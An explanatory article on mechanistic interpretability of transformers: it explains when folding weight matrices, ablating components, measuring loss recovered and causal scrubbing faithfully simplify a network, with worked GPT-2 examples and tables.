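# Justifying simplifications when reverse-engineering neural networks

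## Parts of a transformer and the ways of simplifying them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what algorithm those weights will carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is why it is also called reverse-engineering.

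*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. By the paper's standard, people understand a network's decision-making when their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is demanding because a description that fits only the examples it was drawn from may fail on the next one.

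Researchers rarely analyse a network without simplifying it. A simplification is any change that makes the network easier to analyse, such as multiplying matrices together, leaving out layers, holding quantities fixed, or replacing a layer with something simpler. How much a simplification distorts the network depends largely on which of the network's steps are linear. A linear step multiplies its input by a matrix, so two linear steps in a row are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, the product of the two. If there is a nonlinear step between them, multiplying by that product no longer gives the same result.

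### One token's path

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. An example is the prompt "Mary and John went out, and Mary gave an apple to", given to GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other. The natural next word is "John".

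The model first looks up the last token, "to", in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 entries. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The lookup is linear because it is equivalent to multiplying a matrix by a vector that is one at the token's index and zero elsewhere.

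GPT-2 small then applies twelve layers, each made of an attention layer and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If x is the residual stream, one layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

The bare x and x′ on the right are skip connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, unrolls these equations to show that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. This sum is exact, but its terms are not independent, because each layer's input includes the outputs of earlier layers.

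An attention layer contains several heads, twelve in GPT-2 small, which run in parallel and add their outputs. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head uses three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to turn the normalised stream at every position into a query, a key and a value of 64 entries each. For the token at position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes

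score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √64

A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are positive weights A(i, j) that sum to one, and together they form the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to 768 entries:

output(i) = W_O · Σ_j A(i, j) W_V x_j

In the example, a head at "to" could put most of its weight on "John" and copy that name to the final position. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. In their terms, the QK circuit, built from W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built from W_V and W_O, determines what it copies. The softmax is nonlinear, but once the attention pattern is given, the OV circuit is linear.

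An MLP layer works on each position separately:

output = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

In GPT-2 small, W_1 expands the 768 entries to 3,072 neurons, the activation function σ transforms each neuron's value nonlinearly, and W_2 maps the result back to 768 entries. The original transformer's σ sets negative values to zero, while GPT-2 uses a smoother curve. Because σ sits between the two matrices, they cannot be merged exactly into one. This is a large obstacle because MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues.

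A normalisation step rescales the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. Layer normalisation, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned constant. Only the division is nonlinear, because the standard deviation, a single number per position, changes with the input.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. If the next token is "John", the loss is 0.69 nats when the model gave it a probability of one half and 3.00 nats when the model gave it one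 in twenty. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model on the GPT-2 small design and reached a perplexity of 19.0 on held-out text. That corresponds to an average loss of 2.94 nats, the same as guessing evenly among nineteen tokens.

| Step | Linear? | What an analyst can merge exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, unembedding | Yes | Each with a neighbouring matrix, normalisation permitting |
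| Query and key projections | Yes | W_Q with W_K, inside the score |
| Softmax over scores | No | Nothing across it |
| Value and output projections | Yes | W_O with W_V |
| Adding to the residual stream | Yes | Outputs split into a sum |
| MLP activation function | No | Nothing across it |
| Normalisation | All but the division | Gain and constants, into the next matrix |

Newer models keep this plan but change the details, usually by adding nonlinearity. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, 61 layers and a residual stream of 6,144 entries. Their normalisation no longer subtracts the average. Their MLP layers are gated, meaning that one projection of the input multiplies another. In most layers of the largest model, a router also selects 8 of 192 small MLPs for each token, so the weights used depend on the input. The models encode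 position by rotating the queries and keys, which keeps the score bilinear but makes the product of W_Q and W_K depend on the distance between tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a model that also normalises queries and keys before comparing them, which adds a nonlinear step where GPT-2 has none. Identities that hold for GPT-2 may therefore fail for these newer models.

### Five kinds of simplification

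Analysts simplify these networks in five ways.

- Rewriting exactly: the usual description of attention stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues give each head its own slice of that matrix and add the products, which yields the same output. Folding, the replacement of consecutive linear maps by their single product, also belongs here.
- Dropping: in a two-layer model without MLPs, the same researchers set aside the terms in which information passes through two heads in succession, after measuring that those terms lowered the loss very little.
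- Holding constant: an analyst records the attention patterns on one run, then forces the model to use them on another. This is freezing.
- Replacing: a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, takes that layer's place.
- Merging: a diagram of the components behind some behaviour shows an attention layer, with all its heads, as one node.

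How faithful a simplification is depends on more than the kind of change made. A model with frozen attention patterns reproduces the original exactly on the input that supplied the patterns, but errors can appear as soon as the analyst changes that input. Merging twelve heads into one node changes no output, but it can hide that two of them do opposite things.

### Three claims that sound alike

When researchers write "we ignore layer normalisation", they could mean that they have folded the gain and the constants into the next matrix, which does not change the network's output. They could also mean that they treat the scale in the division as fixed, which is an approximation, or that they have not dealt with normalisation yet. All three are acceptable, but they need different support.

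The claim that a simplified network is algebraically the same as the original covers every possible input, so an analyst has to establish it by derivation. Test data cannot prove it, although a single input on which the outputs differ by more than rounding error refutes it. Even a correct identity may explain little. For example, Oskin writes a token's logit as an exact sum of contributions from individual neurons and attention channels, with the embeddings' share counted separately. An analyst can use the sum to see how much each neuron added to the score for a token such as "John", but not why the neuron fired, because the neuron's activation is an input to the sum.

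The claim that a simplification approximates the original on certain inputs is empirical, and it is incomplete until the analyst specifies the inputs, the measure of error and how much error would be too much. A common measure is loss recovered, the share of the gap in loss between a damaged baseline and the full model that the simplified model closes. This is a measure of output faithfulness, or how closely the outputs match. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the simplified model to reach its outputs by the same steps, which researchers test by perturbing both models and comparing the effects.

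Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder has a different mathematical form from the layer it imitates. This makes it hard to relate an account of the transcoder to the original layer's weights, or to predict what the original will do on a different distribution of text. Their alternative splits the weights themselves into small pieces. On any input, it should be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination without harm, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. This is a much stricter test than matching outputs. So far they have applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers, far smaller than the models now in use.

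Some simplifications limit the scope of a study by postponing a question. Elhage and colleagues trained toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and called the omission "a major weakness" of their work. Their expansion of these models into separate paths is exact, apart from the scale in normalisation, but it does not cover the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer. Postponing a question in this way is reasonable, and small models have taught researchers a good deal about attention. However, it is a mistake to cite the result as if the postponed part had turned out not to matter.

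### Removing a component

The standard way to test whether a part of a network matters is to remove it and see what changes. A component is any part that the analyst treats as a unit, such as a head, a neuron or a path between layers. An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, which is necessary because, as Oskin notes, a transformer has no null value for that output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random from that set.

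These can differ greatly. For example, a head might write a single number to the residual stream, 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half.

| Ablation | Value written instead | Average squared change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11, at random | 2 |

The head's output is a constant, 10, plus a variation of one unit either way that carries all its information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling also keeps the constant, but half of the time it replaces the right variation with a wrong one. If later layers rely on the constant, zero ablation will make this head look vital even though it carries almost no information about the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the more general point that there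 is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that mean ablation of the first-layer heads in a trained model that predicts number sequences raised the squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper takes this as a sign that the heads' outputs hardly depend on their inputs. That seems reasonable because both errors are small, although the error doubled.

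In language models, the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It deletes information about the input, and it can also insert a misleading value that disrupts later layers, which they call spoofing. To estimate the effect of deletion alone, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the loss increase under the best constant was only 11 percent of the increase under zero ablation, 18 percent of that under resampling and 33 percent of that under mean ablation. None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so the excess is spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss increase under all three standard methods.

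Oskin found that how much the replacement value matters depends on the test. When he removed the components that his method had identified as responsible for a prediction, the prediction changed in 81 percent of cases with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampled values. When he kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros do best in the second test because they also delete everything that made the predicted token less likely, regardless of which components were kept. Some researchers also use "resample" for taking a value from a matched prompt with, say, the names swapped. Li and Janson count this as a separate method because such a value still carries information about the original input.

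Even a well-chosen ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these as causal relevance and causal role. If the model stops answering "John" when a head is removed, the head is causally relevant, but it might have been finding the name, copying it or suppressing "Mary". To tell these apart, an analyst has to state what each account predicts about intermediate quantities and then check those predictions. For any simplification, the analyst therefore needs evidence that justifies calling the simpler network the same as the original, calling it a good approximation on stated inputs, or leaving part of it for later.

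## Multiplying weight matrices together

Folding two consecutive weight matrices into their product needs less evidence than any other simplification. The product gives the same result on every input as applying the matrices in turn, so correct folding introduces no error to measure. The analyst still has to check that nothing nonlinear comes between the matrices and that no other part of the network uses or changes the vector passed between them.

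### Inside an attention head

A head applies its output matrix W_O to a weighted average of values. Because W_O is linear, it can move inside the sum over positions:

output(i) = W_O Σ_j A(i, j) W_V x_j = Σ_j A(i, j) (W_O W_V) x_j

The score is a dot product, so the query and key matrices combine in the same way:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) / √64 = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √64

GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to each query and key. Multiplying out (W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ (W_K x_j + b_K) gives the term above plus b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K and b_Qᵀ b_K. The last two do not depend on j, so they shift every score at position i by the same amount. The softmax cancels this shift, so the key bias b_K has no effect on the model. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves that both single-head and multi-head attention have biases that have no effect.

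The product W_O W_V makes an attention head easier to interpret, though it would be a wasteful way to run the model because it has 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two factors together. Multiplying it by the embedding W_E and the unembedding W_U gives W_U W_O W_V W_E, a table of about 50,000 by 50,000 tokens. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head attends to another token, up to the scale in normalisation.

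Elhage and colleagues used such tables to explain mistakes in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. A head's attention depends on both the earlier token and the current one, but the tokens it then promotes depend only on the earlier one. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They also used each table's eigenvalues to look for copying. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying. They warn that the measure is not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

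The nonzero eigenvalues of AB equal those of BA, so an analyst can compute them from a 64-by-64 matrix instead of a 50,000-by-50,000 one. Elhage and colleagues' software mistakenly applied a similar shortcut to the overall size of a product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which depends on the order of the matrices. The corrected diagram for their two-layer model showed more interaction between heads than they first reported.

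### From neurons to logits

An MLP layer's second matrix, W_2 in the equations above, is usually called W_out. Each column of the product W_U W_out corresponds to one neuron and lists how much one unit of that neuron's activation adds to each token's logit. Neurons in the last MLP layer affect the logits only in this way, while neurons in earlier layers also act through the layers after them. Even for the last layer, the product captures only the neurons' contribution to the logits, because the rest comes through the skip connection.

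The length of a column is hard to interpret in gated MLPs, which most newer models use. In these MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second projection of the input. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that multiplying the second projection's weights by any positive number and dividing the neuron's output weights by the same number leaves the MLP's output unchanged. The column's direction is therefore meaningful, but its length becomes meaningful only after the analyst multiplies it by typical activations. Individual neurons still remain distinct. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a rotation mixing several neurons does not pass through a gated MLP, because the activation function works on each neuron separately.

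### Folding the normalisation weights

Layer normalisation ends by multiplying each entry of the normalised vector x by a gain g and adding a bias b. The next matrix W and its own bias c then act on the result. Writing diag g for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

W(g∗x + b) + c = (W diag g) x + (Wb + c)

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, (3, 1). Their average is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised vector x is (1, −1). Let g = (2, 0.5), b = (1, −1) and c = (0, 1), and let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).

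- Step by step: g∗x + b is (3, −1.5). W turns this into (0, 3), and adding c gives (0, 4).
- Folded: W diag g has the rows (2, 1) and (6, 2), and Wb + c is (−1, 0). The new matrix turns x into (1, 4), and adding the new bias gives (0, 4).

An analyst has to fold the gain into every matrix applied to the normalised vector, which in an attention layer are W_Q, W_K and W_V. Subtracting the average is also linear, so the analyst can include it in the same product, but not the division by the standard deviation, which is nonlinear.

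Elhage and colleagues point out one exception. In their models, the residual stream contains only the token's embedding when the first attention layer reads it, so they could normalise every vector in the embedding table in advance, including the division step. This is exact because the vocabulary is finite.

### Why the product is more informative than its factors

Many different sets of weights can implement the same attention head. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey, gives the general rule.

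For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix G, replacing W_V with G W_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V and the head's output unchanged, because G⁻¹ and G cancel. An individual row of W_V therefore has no fixed meaning. The query and key matrices can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output.

In GPT-2 small, G has 4,096 entries, and a head's W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 weights. The ratio is one in 24, which matches Morrow's formula of one in twice the number of heads. Morrow adds that plain gradients never point along these idle directions, but common optimisers, which build up momentum, can still move the weights along them. The particular factors in a trained model therefore depend partly on accidents of the training run.

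Measurements that depend on the individual factors, rather than their product, can mislead. Some pruning methods rank heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and remove the lowest-ranked ones. Kim multiplied each head's W_Q by a number and divided its W_K by the same number, which left all predictions unchanged but rescaled the gradients. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In the most extreme pruning test, on a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the two rankings disagreed on 4 of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model was right 94.84 percent of the time and the other 50.92 percent, about as good as guessing.

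Kim chose these scales deliberately, and the imbalance left by training is much milder. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Rankings still changed under the mildest rescaling in the tests, which covered models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. Removing heads and measuring the change in output avoids the problem because the result does not depend on how the weights are divided between the paired matrices.

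The product still depends on an arbitrary choice of basis for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A single entry of W_O W_V therefore means little by itself, so they extend the product to tokens at both ends.

### What a single matrix cannot show

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that inspecting any single weight matrix cannot distinguish transformers that compute different functions. They start with a target transformer of L layers and a wider one of 4L layers whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. With high probability, pruning the random transformer by setting selected weights to zero can make it approximate the target as closely as desired on inputs of bounded size.

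In the proof, each layer of the target takes up two layers of the random network. After pruning, the other 2L layers pass their input on almost unchanged, and they can sit at any depth. Any matrix W can therefore be placed in one of these layers. Two prunings can then approximate different targets even though the pruned W is identical in both.

A weaker version of this is obvious, since anyone can keep one matrix of a network and change all the others. The theorem adds that the two functions can be any pair of transformers of the given size, and that W can be any matrix in the larger network. It does not show that training produces such networks. The proof adds an adjustable bypass around normalisation that ordinary transformers lack.

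The theorem also does not favour products over factors. The pass-through layer could be identical in both networks, so W_O W_V from that layer would be just as uninformative as W_V. The argument for reading products is that G can be chosen freely. The theorem means that an analyst who interprets one matrix, or one head's product, also has to establish what the rest of the network feeds into it and does with its output. Wen and colleagues say their result does not contradict work that traces whole circuits in a particular model, such as that of Elhage and colleagues.

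Their experiments give some evidence about training, but for attention patterns rather than weights. They trained two-layer transformers with one head and 50-entry vectors to predict closing brackets, and all were at least 97 percent accurate. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of models from 40 random starts was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Small models can therefore learn one task in visibly different ways, but how much they differ depends heavily on the architecture.

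### What TransformerLens folds

Many researchers never fold anything by hand because their software does it when it loads a model. TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, offers five such steps. Its older loader applied four of them by default (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*). The loader recommended in version 3.0, which the maintainer announced in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*).

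| Step | What stays the same | Older loader | New loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold normalisation gain and bias | Logits | On | Off |
| Centre the weights that write to the stream | Logits, if normalisation subtracts the average | On | Off |
| Centre the unembedding | Probabilities, but not logits | On | Off |
| Move value biases into the layer's output bias | The layer's output, but not each head's | On | Off |
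| Refactor W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O | Each head's two products | Off | Off |

Centring means subtracting an average. If every component that reads the stream subtracts the average, the weights that write to the stream can leave it out. Centring the unembedding shifts all logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax's output. The refactoring step uses a singular value decomposition to pick one standard pair of factors for each product. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes this step as experimental.

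Because the default has changed, two studies of "GPT-2 small" may now report different weights and logits for the same model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processing the weights when attributing logits to components, and using the original weights when comparing logits with the original model.

Processing the weights can also change the result of an ablation. Attention weights sum to one, so a head's value bias b_V adds the constant W_O b_V to the output, whatever the head attends to. Zero-ablating the head removes this constant unless the library has already moved it into the layer's bias. A study that reports zero ablations therefore needs to state which version of the weights it used.

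### Where newer architectures get in the way

Rotary position embeddings are the most common way of encoding position in models with standard or grouped attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). They split each query and key into pairs of entries and rotate every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) shows that the two rotations combine into one that depends only on distance. If M_d is the rotation for distance d,

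score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ M_{j−i} W_K) x_j / √64

Folding is still exact, but it gives a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. The plain product W_Qᵀ W_K is correct only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. The key bias no longer cancels, because its contribution now varies with j.

Rotation also makes the factors more meaningful. G now has to commute with the rotations, which by Morrow's count reduces the free numbers in G from 4,096 to 64 for a 64-entry head. Each pair of entries has its own rotation speed, so an analyst can reasonably study the pairs one at a time. Rotation does not affect the product W_O W_V.

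Some newer models normalise queries and keys before comparing them. The score then has W_Qᵀ D W_K in its numerator, where D holds the learned gains, and the sizes of the query and key in its denominator. The query's size sharpens or flattens the whole attention pattern. Because the key's size differs between tokens, it can change which token receives the most attention. The key's size depends on W_Kᵀ W_K, which an analyst cannot recover from the product of W_Q and W_K.

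Normalisation after a layer causes a different problem. OLMo 2, an open model family, normalises the output of a layer's last matrix before adding it to the residual stream. Moving the gain back into that matrix would change what the model divides by, and moving it forward would also rescale everything else in the stream. TransformerLens' loading code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, therefore switches off both gain folding and the centring of writing weights for OLMo 2.

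When several query heads share one key and value head, each head's products remain exact but are no longer independent. *GaugeQuant* notes that all heads in a group must share the same rotation of their values. An analyst who examines the products separately could think these heads read the same directions of the stream by coincidence, when the architecture forces them to.

Centring the unembedding changes the output probabilities of a model that caps its logits. For example, if a model replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), logits of 10 and 20 become 9.6 and 17.5, which are 7.8 apart. Adding 10 to both before the cap leaves them only 5.4 apart, so the probabilities change. TransformerLens therefore does not centre the unembedding in such models. The product W_U W_out still describes the logits before the cap.

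Finally, computers round numbers, and a folded matrix rounds differently from its factors. This rarely matters in 32-bit arithmetic, but TransformerLens advises against processing weights at lower precision. The risk is greater in mixture-of-experts models, where a router selects among small MLPs called experts, because a tiny error can change the selection. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error of the logits at half precision. The library does not fold gains in these models. Algebra would allow it, since the router and every expert read the normalised stream through a matrix, so the restriction comes from the software and from limited precision.

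### Effective embeddings

Analysts who want to read a later head's weights in terms of tokens often replace the embedding by an "effective embedding". They pass each token's embedding e through the first MLP layer and use the result in place of e:

e′ = e + MLP(norm(e))

They then read e′ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e′, or the corresponding product for values, as if it described the model. But in a standard transformer, the first MLP receives e plus the output of the first attention layer and, in GPT-2, a position vector. The procedure looks like folding because it also produces a fixed table with one vector per token, much like the table of normalised embeddings that Elhage and colleagues computed exactly.

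Because the activation function is nonlinear, the analyst cannot add the missing part back later. For example, a neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If the token and the context each contribute 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.6. Either contribution alone gives zero, so the table would show a neuron that never responds to this token. Elhage and colleagues write that, because of the activation function, "we can't linearize through MLP layers as we did attention layers".

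An effective embedding is therefore an approximation that ignores context, and it needs to be tested. An analyst can run the model on ordinary text, compare the first MLP's actual outputs with the table's vectors, and check whether the later head's scores change when those vectors replace the outputs. The error should be small for tokens whose meaning hardly depends on their neighbours and larger for word fragments, which the first layers may have to join together.

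In some models, the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same input in parallel. If such a model also uses rotary position embeddings, its first MLP receives only the token's embedding, so the table gives that MLP's output exactly. But the table omits the first attention layer's output, which later heads also read from the residual stream.

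## Testing a simplification with ablations and loss recovery

An analyst has to measure how far a simplified network departs from the original, unless the simplification is an exact identity. The usual way is to ablate whatever the simplification leaves out and record how much worse the network performs. The result depends on the choice of inputs, replacement value, unit removed, metric and baseline.

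Researchers have developed these tests mainly on circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections hypothesised to produce one behaviour, such as answering "John" to the prompt about Mary and John. Proposing a circuit means claiming that the rest of the network does not matter for that behaviour, which is a drastic simplification.

### Inputs, replacement values and units

Ordinary text is a natural choice for testing a simplification that should hold everywhere, such as a substitute for an MLP layer. It is a poor choice for testing an account of a single behaviour, because most tokens have nothing to do with that behaviour and damage to it would barely change the average loss. Analysts therefore write narrow prompts from templates, and their results are correspondingly narrow. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits in GPT-2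 on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A circuit found on prompts whose answer is the second name mentioned scored only 0.12 on prompts of that kind and −0.25 on prompts whose answer is the first name.

An analyst should also test a simplification on inputs that weren't used to find it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used 2,000 prompts per task to find circuits and another 2,000 to choose among them, and kept 1,000 more for a single final test.

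The best replacement value is disputed. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because the claim under test is usually that a component carries no relevant information about the input, not that the network could do without it. Using the component's value from another random input removes that information but keeps whatever is typical of the component's outputs. Li and Janson object to resampling because of the spoofing described earlier.

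Many studies instead use a counterfactual value, taken from a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail. This disturbs the network less, but the design of the matched prompts helps define the behaviour being studied. In an example from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), using a random name in the matched prompt changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it to a random one.

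Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the value used to replace an ablated activation should depend on the question being asked. When the task is to predict which name comes next, zero ablation destroys the mechanism that makes the network predict a name at all, so a circuit tested that way has to include this mechanism. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves it in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

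An ablation can remove a node or an edge. Removing a node changes its output for every later component that reads it. Removing an edge changes that output for only one reader, by replacing one term in the sum that the reader receives. In Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small, 157 nodes write to the residual stream and 2,041 edges connect them to their readers. The same kind of graph for Qwen3-4B has 43,993 edges.

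Node ablation takes less compute than edge ablation, but only edge ablation can test a hypothesis about particular connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. One version of their test kept only the edges that the circuit search had selected. The other kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge, which raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An analyst who used only the looser test would have attributed accuracy to the circuit that depended on other connections.

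### The metric and the baseline

The most direct metric is the cross-entropy loss on the true next token, but its average can hide large differences between the two networks. If the original network has losses of 2 and 4 on two texts and the simplified one has losses of 4 and 2, both average 3, although the simplified network doesn't match the original on either text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two networks' probabilities on every input. It is never negative, so differences can't cancel out in the average, and it is zero only when the probabilities are identical. To score well on this stricter metric, an explanation has to account for the original network's noise and mistakes as well as its successes.

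To evaluate circuits, many researchers use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. It isolates a choice such as "John" over "Mary", but a circuit could match the original model's logit difference and still give most of its probability to a third word.

The baseline is the damaged network that counts as zero on the scale. With L for average loss,

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_simplified) / (L_baseline − L_full)

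Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0 and the simplified model a loss of 3.4.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 7.4 / 7.8 = 95% |
| Severely damaged model | 7.0 | 3.6 / 4.0 = 90% |
| Mildly damaged model | 3.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 50% |
| Barely damaged model | 3.3 | −0.1 / 0.3 = −33% |

The simplification is the same in every row and raises the loss by 0.4 nats, which increases the perplexity from 20 to 30. Zero ablation often gives a high baseline loss, partly because of spoofing, and so makes simplifications look better than they are. A more demanding baseline is the simplest alternative that the simplification has to beat, such as replacing the component with its mean output or with the best constant. Studies should also report the losses, so that readers can recompute the score with a different baseline.

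### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests whether part of a network matters, but Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test a whole hypothesis about what the parts compute. If a head only detects whether a sentence contains a name, then replacing its output on one sentence that contains a name with its output on another such sentence should not hurt the model's performance. A detailed hypothesis allows many such swaps, and causal scrubbing makes them all at once.

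Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C does not matter.

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "yes", and the test will score the network's output against it.
2. Work backwards from the output. Replace D's value with its value on a random input that also has the answer "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
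3. Replace the values that D receives. On (8, 0, 4), A should find "yes" and B should find "no". Draw a random input for A whose first number exceeds 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and one for B whose second number does not, such as (2, 3, 1).
4. Wherever the hypothesis treats something as unimportant, use a random input without any restriction. This applies to C, and to the second and third numbers as A reads them.
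5. Run the network on this patchwork, record the loss, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average with the original network's loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers "yes", although none of its parts has processed the reference input.

A more specific hypothesis usually scores lower because it allows more swaps. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the right answer allows only swaps between outputs that share an answer, so it recovers 100 percent of the loss without explaining anything. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses of similar detail.

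The method allows a swap only if two inputs agree exactly on the relevant feature, which is awkward for continuous quantities. It also needs a dataset with enough matching inputs, but Redwood Research notes that only one text on the web may have a particular name at three particular positions.

### Induction heads and parentheses

Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers wanted to explain its induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, an induction head can complete a later "Durs" with "ley".

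According to the textbook account, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, while its keys come from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. On a selection of tokens for which induction is often helpful, the model's loss was 0.160. In the baseline, where the induction heads received unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. Testing the claims about values, keys and queries one at a time recovered 90, 79 and 51 percent of this gap, respectively. Testing all three together recovered 35 percent.

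The researchers then let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let queries and values use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also treated three first-layer heads, which attend to repetitions of the current token, as if they attended only to the current token itself. This version recovered 86 percent. A version that left those three heads as they were had reached 91 percent, but the researchers accepted the lower figure to get a more specific account. Induction heads in a two-layer model therefore used more information than the textbook account describes.

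The other network had three layers with two heads each and classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the network's answers among the inputs.

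| Network or hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Roles of the three heads | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the counting heads get their input | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Also how the depth head gets its input | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
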